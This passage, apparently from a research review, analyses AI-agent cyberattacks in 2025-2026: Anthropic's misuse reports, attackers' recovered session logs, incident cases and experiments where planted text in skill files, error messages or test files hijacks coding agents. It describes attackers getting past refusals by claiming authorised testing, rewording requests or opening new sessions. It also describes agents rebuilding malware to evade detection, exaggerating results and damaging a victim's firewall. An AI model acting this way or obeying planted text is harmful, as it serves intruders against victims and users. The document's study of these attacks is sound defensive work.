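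The drawback of adding the scores is that this user ranks above one who scores 5 on everything, for a sum of 15, and who did attack somebody. Guru and colleagues accept this because the score is meant to identify which cases deserve attention, not to forecast success. A rise in scores therefore does not necessarily mean a rise in successful attacks.

The share of accounts scored at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16, but their mix shifted a little. Observations of users looking up accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and those of automated data theft by 6.2%, while observations of tool development fell by 12% and those of phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues take this shift as a sign that more attackers are using the model inside networks they have already entered.

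Better detection could produce the same pattern, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed. Suppose that 600 low-risk and 300 higher-risk attackers use the model in each half-year. If the developer catches a third of each group, it bans 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers, so the higher-risk share of bans is 33%. If it later catches 85% of the higher-risk group and still a third of the low-risk group, it bans 255 higher-risk and 200 low-risk attackers, and the share rises to 56% even though the attackers have not changed.

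It would be surprising if detection had improved that much, and only for the worse attackers. But detection of those attackers surely improved somewhat. Anthropic began building its classifier for agent-run extortion around the middle of the study year and expanded its detection again after GTG-1002. The rise is therefore probably partly real and partly the result of better detection, and the two can't be separated using the published numbers.

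The 80% figure may also partly reflect which accounts were easiest to describe. The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned that year, chosen because investigators had enough detail to identify techniques. A coding agent leaves a long trail of commands, which gives investigators much more detail than a few questions to a chatbot.

The study is more persuasive about which measures fail to identify a dangerous user. Technical skill and the number of techniques used correlated only weakly with risk (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users. It stood out for the framework that linked its techniques, and ATT&CK has no category for such a framework.

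Lateral movement was the best single marker. The 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that gap may come from Anthropic's scoring, which gives such techniques heavy weight.

Anthropic has used these findings to adjust its classifiers. On its most capable models, it now also blocks some requests as they arrive, such as those to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals keep using the models for work that attackers and defenders have in common.

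### Three operations from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical. These cases show what capable or determined attackers did with agents, including much of the lateral movement and cloud work that was rare among the 832 accounts.

Anthropic assesses that GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation consistent with public reporting on the group called Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. The attackers stole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

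Agents ran much of the routine work, while people chose each target and refined the agents' instructions. Some agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected again. Defenders have traditionally relied on attackers needing time to rebuild their tools after each new detection. If agents can do this with little effort, recognising known malware becomes much less useful as a defence, though monitoring for unusual behaviour may hold up better.

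This case also has the best outside support. The group compromised at least three suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, and Anthropic says that Microsoft described the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. The match makes the intrusions more credible, but does not by itself show how much of the work Claude did.

The operators of GTG-10007 were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and at least two were undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations and broke into several, including an education-technology company from which they took students' personal data. Their agents also searched for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and kept working while the operators were away. An agent would study a product's code, identify a possible flaw, write code to exploit it, test it on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory,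 and revise it until it worked.

One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in one major security product. Google's experts had rated preparing the malicious code as the stage of an average attack that takes the most resources, and this group had largely automated it. Its members were not novices. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another.

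GTG-50014 covers several criminal groups that Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They mostly started with stolen credentials. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for keys that programmers had left inside.

In one attack, a single stolen developer token led to full administrative control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. In another, attackers broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

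One stolen credential often leads to others, and an agent can read unfamiliar settings quickly enough to find them before anyone cancels the first. The operators often did not understand the systems they were in and left the details to the agent. One carelessly exposed the address of his own server. This suggests that agents can make up for some lack of skill, at least when the attacker already has a valid credential.

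The three hours measure the speed of an attack but not uplift, because Anthropic gives no comparable time for a skilled person working by hand. Its broader claim, that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, is an expert judgement, like Klein's estimate of a team of ten. Anthropic also found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious breaches, a human directed every step of the operation.

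### Why other developers report less of this

OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in October 2025 that attackers ["bolt AI onto old playbooks"](S16) to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities.

By then OpenAI had acted against more than 40 networks of all kinds. Its 2026 reports have focused on other forms of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* lists cases of romance scams, other fraud and covert influence operations. The *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a Chinese influence campaign against American data centres, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers Russian and Iranian propaganda.

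OpenAI and Anthropic may attract different users, look for different things or choose different cases to publish, so the difference between their reports doesn't show that attackers leave OpenAI's agents alone. The contrast with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is also partly a matter of emphasis, since Anthropic too found familiar techniques in every operation of 2026. Anthropic says the change is in how much effort the work takes, which is compatible with OpenAI's remark about speed.

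### No cyber misuse found on Fable and Mythos

All the cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or the Mythos-class models. It attributes this to safeguards that greatly reduce those models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

That may well be right, but other explanations fit too. Anthropic restricted early access to Mythos, and Mythos Preview dates only from April 2026, so attackers had less opportunity to misuse it. They may also have had little need for it, given what they achieved with the other models. And some misuse may have gone undetected, particularly if the people who can get past the strongest safeguards are also the best at hiding their activity.

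Lack of interest is not the whole explanation, because one criminal group, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a pre-release Claude model. All of them failed. For that group, at least, access controls stopped it before any refusal or classifier came into play. Comparing the number of harmful requests that Anthropic blocked on Fable and Mythos with the number of people using them would help to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of restricted access.

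## What investigators found in attackers' logs and on breached systems

AI developers choose which misuse to publish, but other people can also examine the traces attackers leave on machines. Some investigators have recovered attackers' working files, including records of their sessions with coding agents. Others have reconstructed attacks from what remained on victims' systems, which usually contain much less information about the agent.

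### What a session log contains

Coding agents usually save a record of each session on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, has collected such records from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. A full log contains the user's requests, the commands the agent ran, their output and any refusals. Investigators can therefore see which steps the attacker asked for and which the agent chose, which they can rarely tell from the victim's computers.

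Logs also help when an agent exaggerates, as Claude did to the operators of GTG-1002. A log can contain the agent's false claims, but it also contains the target machine's response to each command, so an investigator can check whether a login succeeded.

### A low-skilled attacker and 14 companies

The fullest published case is in OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026). An attacker had broken into a server and was using it to attack other organisations. Before cleaning the machine, the server's owner copied the attacker's working directory and gave the copy to the researchers. The directory held more than 1,000 agent sessions, mostly with Claude Code and a few with Codex, along with tools and records from breaches of at least 14 companies.

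The attacker gave Claude very little direction, often naming a target and asking for reconnaissance in a couple of words, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had access, and collected data and credentials. After each success, it wrote a report in the style of a professional security test that estimated the stolen data's value in dollars.

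OALABS Research identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old at publication. *Mythos Buster*, a commentary on the flyingpenguin blog, emphasises that a novice needed nothing newer. That seems right for these 14 companies, but they may have been easy targets, and the case doesn't show how the same attacker would have done against a well-defended company.

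Across those sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one. The attacker presented his requests as part of an authorised security test, and when a model blocked one, he usually got past the block by rewording the request. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. The models often identified this as something a real security test would not include, but he eventually got a list of options that included extortion, selling access and stealing funds directly. He had the data by then, so refusing these requests would not have prevented the breach.

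Ten blocks in 1,000 sessions is a rate of about 1%. This figure is rough because the attacker had copied his Claude installation from a software developer whose server he broke into in February, and the directory still held some of the developer's harmless sessions. One session can also contain many requests, and the count may leave out times when a model refused in ordinary words.

The evidence that the attacker had little skill is fairly good. He asked Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name and education, and he later confirmed his home internet address to the agent while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines. His short requests are weaker evidence, because an expert may also write them when the agent needs no more detail. However, he was not a complete beginner. His files contained several other stolen copies of Claude, which suggests he routinely took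 over other people's agents.

Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. An agent that can get a novice into 14 companies may not give him the contacts or judgement to profit from the access.

OALABS Research itself ran into several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for analysing the logs. Its editor, a professional reverse engineer, cites such experiences in arguing against stricter refusals. He thinks they would hamper legitimate security work while attackers moved to less restricted models such as Kimi. He also thinks such a model could probably repeat these attacks, but the attacker used Claude for nearly all of the recovered sessions, so there is too little evidence in them to tell.

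### A ransomware operator, a reversed refusal and a broken firewall

Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (August 2026) covered research by the security company Gambit Security into a more experienced kind of criminal. A suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, during intrusions into six organisations in late June. Gambit linked the same person to two earlier compromises. The victims included an Australian energy utility and companies in finance, manufacturing and food services.

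The agent was particularly useful for working out what to steal. An intruder in an unfamiliar company may find dozens of databases with uninformative names. In one breach, the operator asked which of the victim's databases mattered most, and Claude ranked them, pointing to the live production database and the store of client documents. It then made compressed copies of two databases, transferred one copy to the operator's machine and deleted that copy from the victim's server.

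In another intrusion, Claude identified that it was working on a live system without confirmed authorisation and refused to continue. The operator opened a new session, claimed to have permission for a security test and repeated the request, and Claude complied. A new session normally starts without the earlier conversation, so Claude had no record of its refusal. The developer's monitoring can in principle link the two sessions, so a refusal followed immediately by a new claim of permission is a useful warning sign.

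Claude also made a serious mistake at the Australian utility. After failing to change the firewall's settings, it downloaded the firewall's configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version. The firewall then became unreachable. Mistakes like this can do damage the intruder never intended, and an outage can also expose the intruder by attracting attention. In other intrusions, the agent left behind descriptions and labels that could have given the attack away.

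Gambit also studied Zerofot, an operation that searched the internet for accidentally exposed files and extracted credentials from them. Its operator built the main tool with Codex and Claude Code, after telling Codex that the work was for an authorised hacking competition. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, Zerofot collected 2,975 working credentials, about 60 a day, from 1,742 machines.

The coding agents helped build the tool before the collection began. Once such a tool exists, it can run without them, so no refusal or account ban will stop it. Gambit's last case is RAGE, a framework that installs cryptocurrency miners on other people's servers. Its developers apparently generated much of the code with AI, and once RAGE is in use, a DeepSeek model advises the operator on running the compromised machines.

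### Bissa: an agent as engineering help

Crediting an agent with everything an attacker did while using it can be misleading, as The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) shows. Investigators found an exposed server with more than 13,000 files from an operation that scanned millions of websites for a known flaw in popular web software. The scanner's log listed more than 900 successful exploits. The server had been active since at least September 2025, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*.

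The recovered transcripts show that the operator used Claude Code to read the scanner's code, find out why the scanner missed some targets, review test results and write documentation good enough to rebuild parts of the system from. OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, was set up on the same server with a Claude model and helped coordinate the work.

The scanner, not Claude, delivered the exploits used to break into the 900 companies. Claude's help may well have increased the number of companies breached, but nobody knows by how much. The operator's data stores from September and November 2025 might have allowed a comparison over time, but only the store begun in December still had recoverable contents.

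The archives of stolen files contained more than 65,000 entries but only a little over 30,000 distinct file names, because the scanner had uploaded many files repeatedly. The investigators could not establish how the operator got in for two of the three victims that The DFIR Report describes in detail. They also found a module for attacking a second flaw, but the attack code was missing and they found no sign that the module had ever worked.

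### Logs from many attackers

Cisco Talos published the broadest collection of attackers' logs in August 2026. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had exposed the logs by accident. The logs cover work ranging from spam to searching for unknown flaws, and they include failures, which victims and AI developers seldom describe.

| Operator | What the agent did | Resistance from the model | Result |
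|---|---|---|---|
| A novice who controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions | Wrote tools for flooding websites with traffic | Strong, but only after it had delivered the basic tool | A working tool that was hard to improve |
| A Portuguese-speaking tester, possibly working partly for clients | Ran more than 500 shell actions in 64 sessions | Inconsistent | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack, with no login found |
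| A Chinese speaker who described the work as a hacking competition | Performed more than 4,200 actions in two sessions | None described | Access to camera recordings, but a failed attempt to take over a server |
| A Spanish speaker who targeted small apps inside Telegram | Tested apps and exploited their flaws | A commercial model resisted, so the operator switched to an uncensored one | Data on over 1,300 users of one app |
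| The operators of Hephaestus, an attack framework | Ran intrusions from reconnaissance to lasting access | Little or none | Several compromises, mostly in Southeast Asia |

Most operators got around refusals with simple claims, such as saying they owned the target, but the Hephaestus operators mostly avoided being refused. Like GTG-1002, they divided the work among many specialised agents, in their case more than a dozen.

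Late or inconsistent refusals still slowed some attackers. The novice with the televisions had to argue with the model over each improvement, and he could not make the changes himself. The Spanish speaker lost time on the commercial model before turning to the uncensored one. A refusal can slow an attacker who depends on one model, but it does much less to stop someone who has another available.

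The logs also record the work of a security researcher who seems to have been entirely legitimate. He gave the agent lists of permitted and forbidden targets, and it helped him document more than 40 flaws for a company's bug bounty programme.

Cisco Talos concludes that the attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. Novices in its collection built limited tools and struggled to repair them, while experts built effective attack platforms. The pattern is plausible, but part of it may come from how the investigators judged skill. They considered the quality of what people produced as well as the questions they asked, so people who got good results were more likely to be classed as skilled.

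The OALABS case fits the pattern poorly, because a low-skilled operator breached at least 14 companies. Anthropic goes further and says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. These findings are compatible if agents help novices enough to exploit known flaws in poorly defended systems and help experts more, with harder work. Investigators would then learn little about an attacker's skill from finding competent code on a breached server, even though skill still affected the outcome. Testing this would require measuring people's skill before giving them an agent.

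In one Talos case, it is unclear whether the agent was involved in the attack at all. A Turkish-speaking operator ran a cryptocurrency-mining network of up to 582 compromised machines, and AI was present throughout the wider server environment. The agent's conversations show it repairing services and scheduling tasks, but none connects it to the mining tools.

### What incident responders could see

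Incident responders, who help organisations during or after a breach, can see the attacker's commands. But unless the attacker leaves agent files behind, responders have to infer whether a person, a script or an agent produced those commands.

Speed alone is weak evidence that an attacker used an agent, because ordinary scripts have long been able to send hundreds of commands a minute. Unlike a script, an agent can read unexpected output and choose a sensible next step without waiting for a person. Signs of such adaptation, or files containing instructions for an agent, should therefore count for more than speed.

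In September 2026, Google and its incident response company, Mandiant, described a case with this kind of evidence. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a group of agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt, and instruction files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents attacked other organisations from the victim's own internet addresses and handled technical problems without an operator. They compromised thousands of third-party credentials in under six hours.

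The six hours cover only the mass theft, not the earlier break-in that made it possible. Google also says it has not observed a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. A suspected Chinese espionage group had tried to use Google's Gemini to build an automated framework for the early stages of an intrusion, but Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets before it got further. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, nevertheless told The Hacker News for *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) that all attackers can now be assumed to use AI in some way. Defenders can use that as a working assumption, but it isn't an estimate of how many attackers use agents.

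The evidence of AI use is weaker in an intrusion that Sygnia, an incident response firm, described in July 2026. A lone attacker went from first access to broad control of a large company's AWS environment in about 72 hours. Elektrine's *Sygnia*, a summary of the firm's findings, calls the use of AI "apparent". Sygnia inferred it from the attacker's scripts, structured reports and many simultaneous actions. The firm found no new malware and no previously unknown flaws.

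Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* adds that the victim had gaps in its monitoring, identity controls and incident preparation, so weak defences may explain some of the attack's speed. Reports differ on the outcome. ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) mentions an extortion attempt, whereas OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* says the attacker successfully extorted the victim.

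Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed a shorter intrusion on 10 May 2026. The attacker exploited a recently disclosed flaw in an internet-facing programming tool and found two cloud credentials on the machine. The attacker used these to get a login key from the breached company's store of secrets, used the key to get through a gateway to an internal database, and copied the whole database in less than two minutes. The attacker also spread 12 requests over 11 internet addresses in 22 seconds, so that monitoring any single address would miss them.

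Sysdig attributes the steps after entry to an agent. It observed the sequence of steps but inferred the agent's role from how the attacker behaved. Speed is weak evidence of an agent here, because a prepared script could have copied the database or spread the requests just as quickly. Signs that the attacker adapted to what each credential gave access to would be stronger evidence.

An earlier Sysdig case shows how uncertain such clues can be. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that the attacker's script tried to reach AWS accounts that did not exist, and that the researchers thought a model had invented them. But the example account number that Hackread prints is a standard placeholder in AWS's documentation, so a person who carelessly copied an example could have made the same mistake. The evidence that the attacker gained administrative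 control quickly is much stronger than the evidence for what made that speed possible.

In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Unit 42, the threat intelligence and incident response arm of Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack on a company it helped afterwards. Agents gathered credentials, took over the company's store of secrets and used its AI services for further work. The attacker said during negotiations that he had used leading AI models. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate his abilities, since he was demanding a ransom, but the investigators also found parallel calls to several models and files used to pass information between agents.

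That attack took less than ten hours and only partly succeeded. Rules protecting the company's shared code blocked an attempt to plant lasting backdoors, without anyone having to recognise that an agent was involved.

Cisco, Google, Palo Alto Networks, Sygnia, Sysdig and Gambit all sell security products or services, and Unit 42 ends its account by recommending its own service against AI-driven threats. They benefit when customers believe that attacks have become faster, although several also report findings that make the threat look less novel. Their commercial interest gives readers more reason to doubt their explanations than basic facts such as which systems the attacker entered, because a victim can often check those facts against its own records.

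### The cases side by side

In the table, "not established" means the published evidence does not settle the point. The last column rates the evidence for the agent's role in the breach, because the breach itself is often much better documented.

| Case | Attacker's skill | Agent's role | Time | Refusals | Outcome | Evidence of the agent's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OALABS Research | Low | Nearly all the technical work | No single timed attack | Ten recorded blocks, mostly about making money | At least 14 companies breached, no proven income | Strong: full session logs |
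| Gambit's ransomware case | Not established | Reconnaissance, scripts and choice of data | Six victims in late June | One described, then reversed in a new session | Database stolen, firewall knocked out | Good: detailed account of requests and responses |
| Cisco Talos | Novice to expert | From writing code to running whole intrusions | Varied | Inconsistent and often late | From failed attacks to repeated compromises | Strong where conversations survive |
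| Bissa | Competent | Engineering help for a scanner | Active for at least seven months | None described | More than 900 successful exploits | Strong for the engineering, weak for its effect |
| Google and Mandiant | Not established | Scanning, theft and troubleshooting | Under 6 hours, after the first break-in | None described | Thousands of credentials compromised | Good: details of the agents' instructions |
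| Sygnia | Not established | Probably scripts and coordination | About 72 hours | Not established | Broad cloud compromise and extortion | Moderate: inferred from files and activity |
| Sysdig, May 2026 | Not established | Probably the steps after entry | Database copied in under 2 minutes | Not established | Internal database stolen | Moderate: inferred from behaviour |
| Unit 42 | Able to direct several agents | Most of the tactical work | Under 10 hours | Not established | Administrative control and a ransom demand | Good: agent files and the attacker's claim |

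The times in the table measure different things, so a ranking by speed would be misleading. Two minutes covers one step, six hours covers a mass attack launched from a system the attacker already controlled, and 72 hours covers an intrusion from first access to broad control.

### Missing attackers and missing comparisons

Almost every log in these cases survived because somebody made a mistake. The attacker in the OALABS case worked on another person's server, and the Bissa operator left a server open. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes an active campaign against government and financial systems that was found in a directory exposed to the internet. Oasis Security also obtained its evidence from an attacker's infrastructure, including logs of Claude's part in the theft of about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies.

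Careful attackers may delete their logs or keep them on machines that nobody else can reach. They may also avoid commercial models. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of running open-weight models inside cloud systems the group had broken into, where no AI developer could monitor the requests. If careful attackers are also more skilled, the recovered logs will tend to understate what skilled attackers can do with agents. The logs may also overstate how often attackers use commercial models.

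Failed attacks are also missing from incident reports, because organisations call in responders when a breach has done damage or at least caused alarm. An agent that tries a thousand targets and breaches none may never appear in a report. The Talos logs partly fill this gap, but they come from whichever attackers left them exposed, so dividing successes by attempts in them would not give a success rate for attackers in general.

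The largest gap in this evidence is that nobody timed a similar attacker against the same systems without an AI agent. Experts have instead made plausible estimates. Unit 42 estimates that its ten-hour attack would normally have taken people about two weeks, and ThaiCERT says the attack Sygnia investigated would have taken one person several weeks.

Even the size of the claimed gain depends on how the time is counted. Two calendar weeks is about 34 times as long as ten hours. Each person working ten eight-hour days in those two weeks would spend 80 hours, or eight times as long. Neither ratio includes the time the attacker spent preparing the agents, which can be considerable, as it was for GTG-1002.

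## Experiments in which planted text takes over a coding agent

The attackers in the recovered logs gave their agents orders directly. An outsider with no account or foothold can sometimes give orders to another person's agent by writing text that it will read. Researchers study this kind of hijacking on isolated machines containing fake secrets, where they plant the text and count how often the agent follows it.

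### How a file can pose as an instruction

Most software keeps instructions apart from data. A spreadsheet program won't delete files just because a cell contains the words "delete all files". A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. Training a model to give the user's words priority makes the right response more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

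An agent that ignored everything it read would be useless, though. A project's documentation may ask contributors to run the tests before saving a change, and an error message may name a missing package that the programmer needs. Following such text is a large part of the agent's job, so an attacker only has to write text that resembles it.

An agent that follows planted text acts with the user's permissions. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem: a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Suppose a stranger can post bug reports on a company's project page but can't log in to its servers. If an employee's agent carries out a request in one of those reports, the stranger is in effect using the employee's access. The servers receive ordinary commands from a valid account and will normally accept them.

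Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, describe this as a mismatch of authority. The team that runs a testing service may properly use it to report that a test has failed, but has no authority over the files and keys on another programmer's machine. When the agent turns the report into commands, the report's contents can affect those files and keys anyway.

### Where an attacker can plant the text

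| Route | Who can plant text there | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files, such as documentation, build settings and tests | Anyone whose change the project accepts, or who takes over a contributor's account | While exploring, building or testing the project |
| Rule files, which list a project's conventions for agents | The same people, or anyone who publishes a rule file for others to copy | Usually at the start of a session |
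| Skill files, which hold instructions and scripts for one kind of job | Anyone who publishes a skill in a public collection | When the skill seems relevant to the task |
| Issues (fault reports and requests) and proposed changes | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | When the user asks the agent to deal with them |
| Packages of shared code | The package's maintainers, or whoever takes over their account | When the agent installs the package or reads its documentation |
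| Tool servers, which offer the agent extra tools | Whoever runs the server | When the agent loads the list of tools, and after each call |
| Live services that the agent tests against | Whoever controls the service | When a request gets a response |

Rule and skill files deserve particular suspicion because they exist to instruct the agent. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks only for a small edit while a malicious rule tells the agent to read credentials or upload project files first. AIShellJack, a 2025 collection of such attacks, contains 314 malicious payloads that cover 70 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue. That range suggests that planted text can request almost anything an intruder might do through a shell. How often agents comply varies greatly between experiments.

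### Skill files that hide a harmful command

The largest of these experiments covers skill files. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, took 471 commands from a public library that security teams use to rehearse real attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 skill files. The researchers then asked two agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, to build a simple web app in a project containing one of the files. Both agents could run commands without approval. Programmers at Transurban, a toll-road company that took part in the study, had access to both agents.

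Gemini CLI accepted the planted command in 95.5% to 96.1% of its runs and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%, depending on how the researchers resolved doubtful cases. The choice of model used to write the description made little difference. Across all 5,629 completed runs, the agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 1.99%. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the planted step or mentioned it without carrying it out. In 74 runs, Qwen Code also skipped the step because it seemed irrelevant to a web app, which protected the user as well as recognising the threat would have.

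Yang and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent said it would run the command, so these rates measure acceptance. They confirmed that a command was executed in only one of the 5,629 runs. They attribute this to their set-up, which stopped each agent after 120 seconds and limited what it could write. That explanation is plausible, but the study still provides almost no evidence about completed attacks.

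Even acceptance was hard to judge for Qwen Code, which often mentioned the planted step without clearly committing to it. Three small language models read each transcript and voted, and their separate estimates of its acceptance rate were 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%. One of the researchers therefore labelled a sample of transcripts without seeing the votes, and those labels implied a rate of 70.9%, close to the majority vote. The reported figure is probably about right for this definition of success, though it depends on one person's reading of ambiguous text.

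### The same text in a document and in an error message

Fu and colleagues tested an attack that reaches a coding agent through a service it calls. Programmers can hardly avoid this route, because large projects divide work among teams, and one team's agent often has to test its code against another team's service. The attacker controls that service and puts instructions in its error messages, but can't directly access the victim's machine and has to wait for the agent to make a request.

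The researchers built the same small to-do application in four programming languages and ran five models in a simple research harness. They tried ten attacks, including stealing keys, installing an unwanted package and deleting the agent's own records. They ran each combination 15 times, and the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of the 3,000 trials (94.8%). Merely describing the harmful action did not count as success, and a theft counted only if the exact fake key arrived at a mock server.

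In the most informative part of the study, Fu and colleagues varied only where the text appeared. They put the same wording in a document, a log and an error message, and each time told the agent to inspect that source. Each figure below comes from 45 trials.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
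| Error message in reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A reply to the agent's own request probably looks more like the next step of the job than a paragraph in a document does. A tester who planted text only in documents would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed it.

The commercial agents resisted more attacks than the research harness, but still carried out more than half of them. On the Python version of the application, GPT-5.4-mini carried out 84.7% of the attacks in the research harness and 61.3% in Codex, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 98.0% in the research harness and 58.7% in Claude Code. Results varied by attack. Both products deleted the agent's records in every trial but never loosened file permissions or added the attacker's login key. The fake key for logging in to other machines reached the mock server in 93.3% of Codex trials and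 60% of Claude Code trials.

Some of the products' resistance depended on wording. Fu and colleagues took the three attacks that the products had resisted most and asked for the same result in more general terms. Success rates rose from between 0% and 13.3% to between 33.3% and 73.3%.

An attacker who controls a live service can also choose each message according to what the agent has already done. When the service did this in one experiment, all three models tested went from exploring the machine to sending out a credential in every trial. In another experiment, the hijacked agent copied the planted text into a new test file, where a fresh agent found it and did the same. Each of the three models passed the text on five times. This shows that planted text can spread from agent to agent, but Fu and colleagues do not claim to have measured how reliably it would.

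A cruder attack only wasted money. The service got agents to retry a failing step 100 times, and average use rose from about 6,000 tokens to 12 million. The research harness had no step limit, and an ordinary spending cap would have prevented most of the waste.

### When the planted content is code

Planted content can work without persuading the model. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid data-stealing code in the build settings or test files of 20 real open-source projects. The code ran whenever the project's build or tests ran, so a programmer doing the work by hand could have triggered it too. The experiment measures whether the agent's work triggers the code before the agent notices it.

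Zhu and colleagues studied the honest user's role in these attacks. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4 in 1,920 set-ups that varied the task, the wording of the request and any skills or rules supplied. An attack succeeded if the contents of a chosen file reached a mock server.

| Task | Attacks that succeeded | Runs in which the agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
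| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

An agent asked to run the tests was about five times as likely to leak the file as one asked to fix a bug. Bug fixing seems safer mainly because the agent often never runs the poisoned file. Agents almost never gave a warning while fixing bugs. This doesn't explain the difference between testing and installing, because agents usually read the poisoned file in both tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat build settings as something to check and test files as something to run.

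The effect of the request's wording is much less certain. The researchers collected 635 real requests to coding agents from social media, sorted them into 15 styles and tested three. Attacks succeeded in 20.5% of runs with very terse requests, compared with 25.8% with a plain request. After adjustment for task and settings, the p-value was 0.036, which would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The researchers also chose the three styles because they stood out in a preliminary run on part of the same benchmark, which makes chance differences more likely to look real.

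*Beyond the Payload* gives two incompatible explanations for the drop. A terse request may make the agent explore more thoroughly and discover the poisoned file, or it may make the agent do less work and stop before reaching the file. The study's other results fit the second explanation better, since agents given terse requests completed fewer of their tasks (54.7% against 62.3%) and gave slightly fewer warnings. Users would gain little from writing terse requests for safety if the agent avoids danger only by leaving the job unfinished.

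The harness made a larger difference than the wording. When asked to run the tests, GPT-5.4 leaked the file in 44.7% of runs in Codex but in 13.1% of runs in OpenCode, an open-source agent. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked it in 12.2%. A result for a model in one harness may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model behaves in another.

### Why the headline rates can't be compared

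| Experiment | Agent | Runs | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini CLI | 2,816 | The agent says it will run the command, or runs it | 95.5–96.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code | 2,813 | The same | 71.6–74.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | Five models in a research harness | 3,000 | The agent completes the harmful action | 94.8% |
| Fu and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 150 | The same | 61.3% |
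| Fu and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | The same | 58.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1,920 | The stolen file reaches a mock server | 8.6–45.5%, by task |

The studies in this table tested agents in different ways, so their results don't show that Gemini CLI is twice as easy to hijack as Codex. Yang and colleagues counted Gemini CLI as refusing only if it never committed to the command, while Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if stolen data arrived somewhere. The planted material ranged from instructions for the agent to code that runs by itself. In Fu and colleagues' experiments every agent had to deal with the compromised service, whereas some of Zhu and colleagues' agents finished without opening the poisoned file. Even an average within one study depends on which attacks the researchers chose to include.

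Yang and colleagues' own breakdown by type of command shows how much the endpoint matters.

| What the planted command was for | Gemini CLI accepted | Qwen Code accepted |
|---|---|---|
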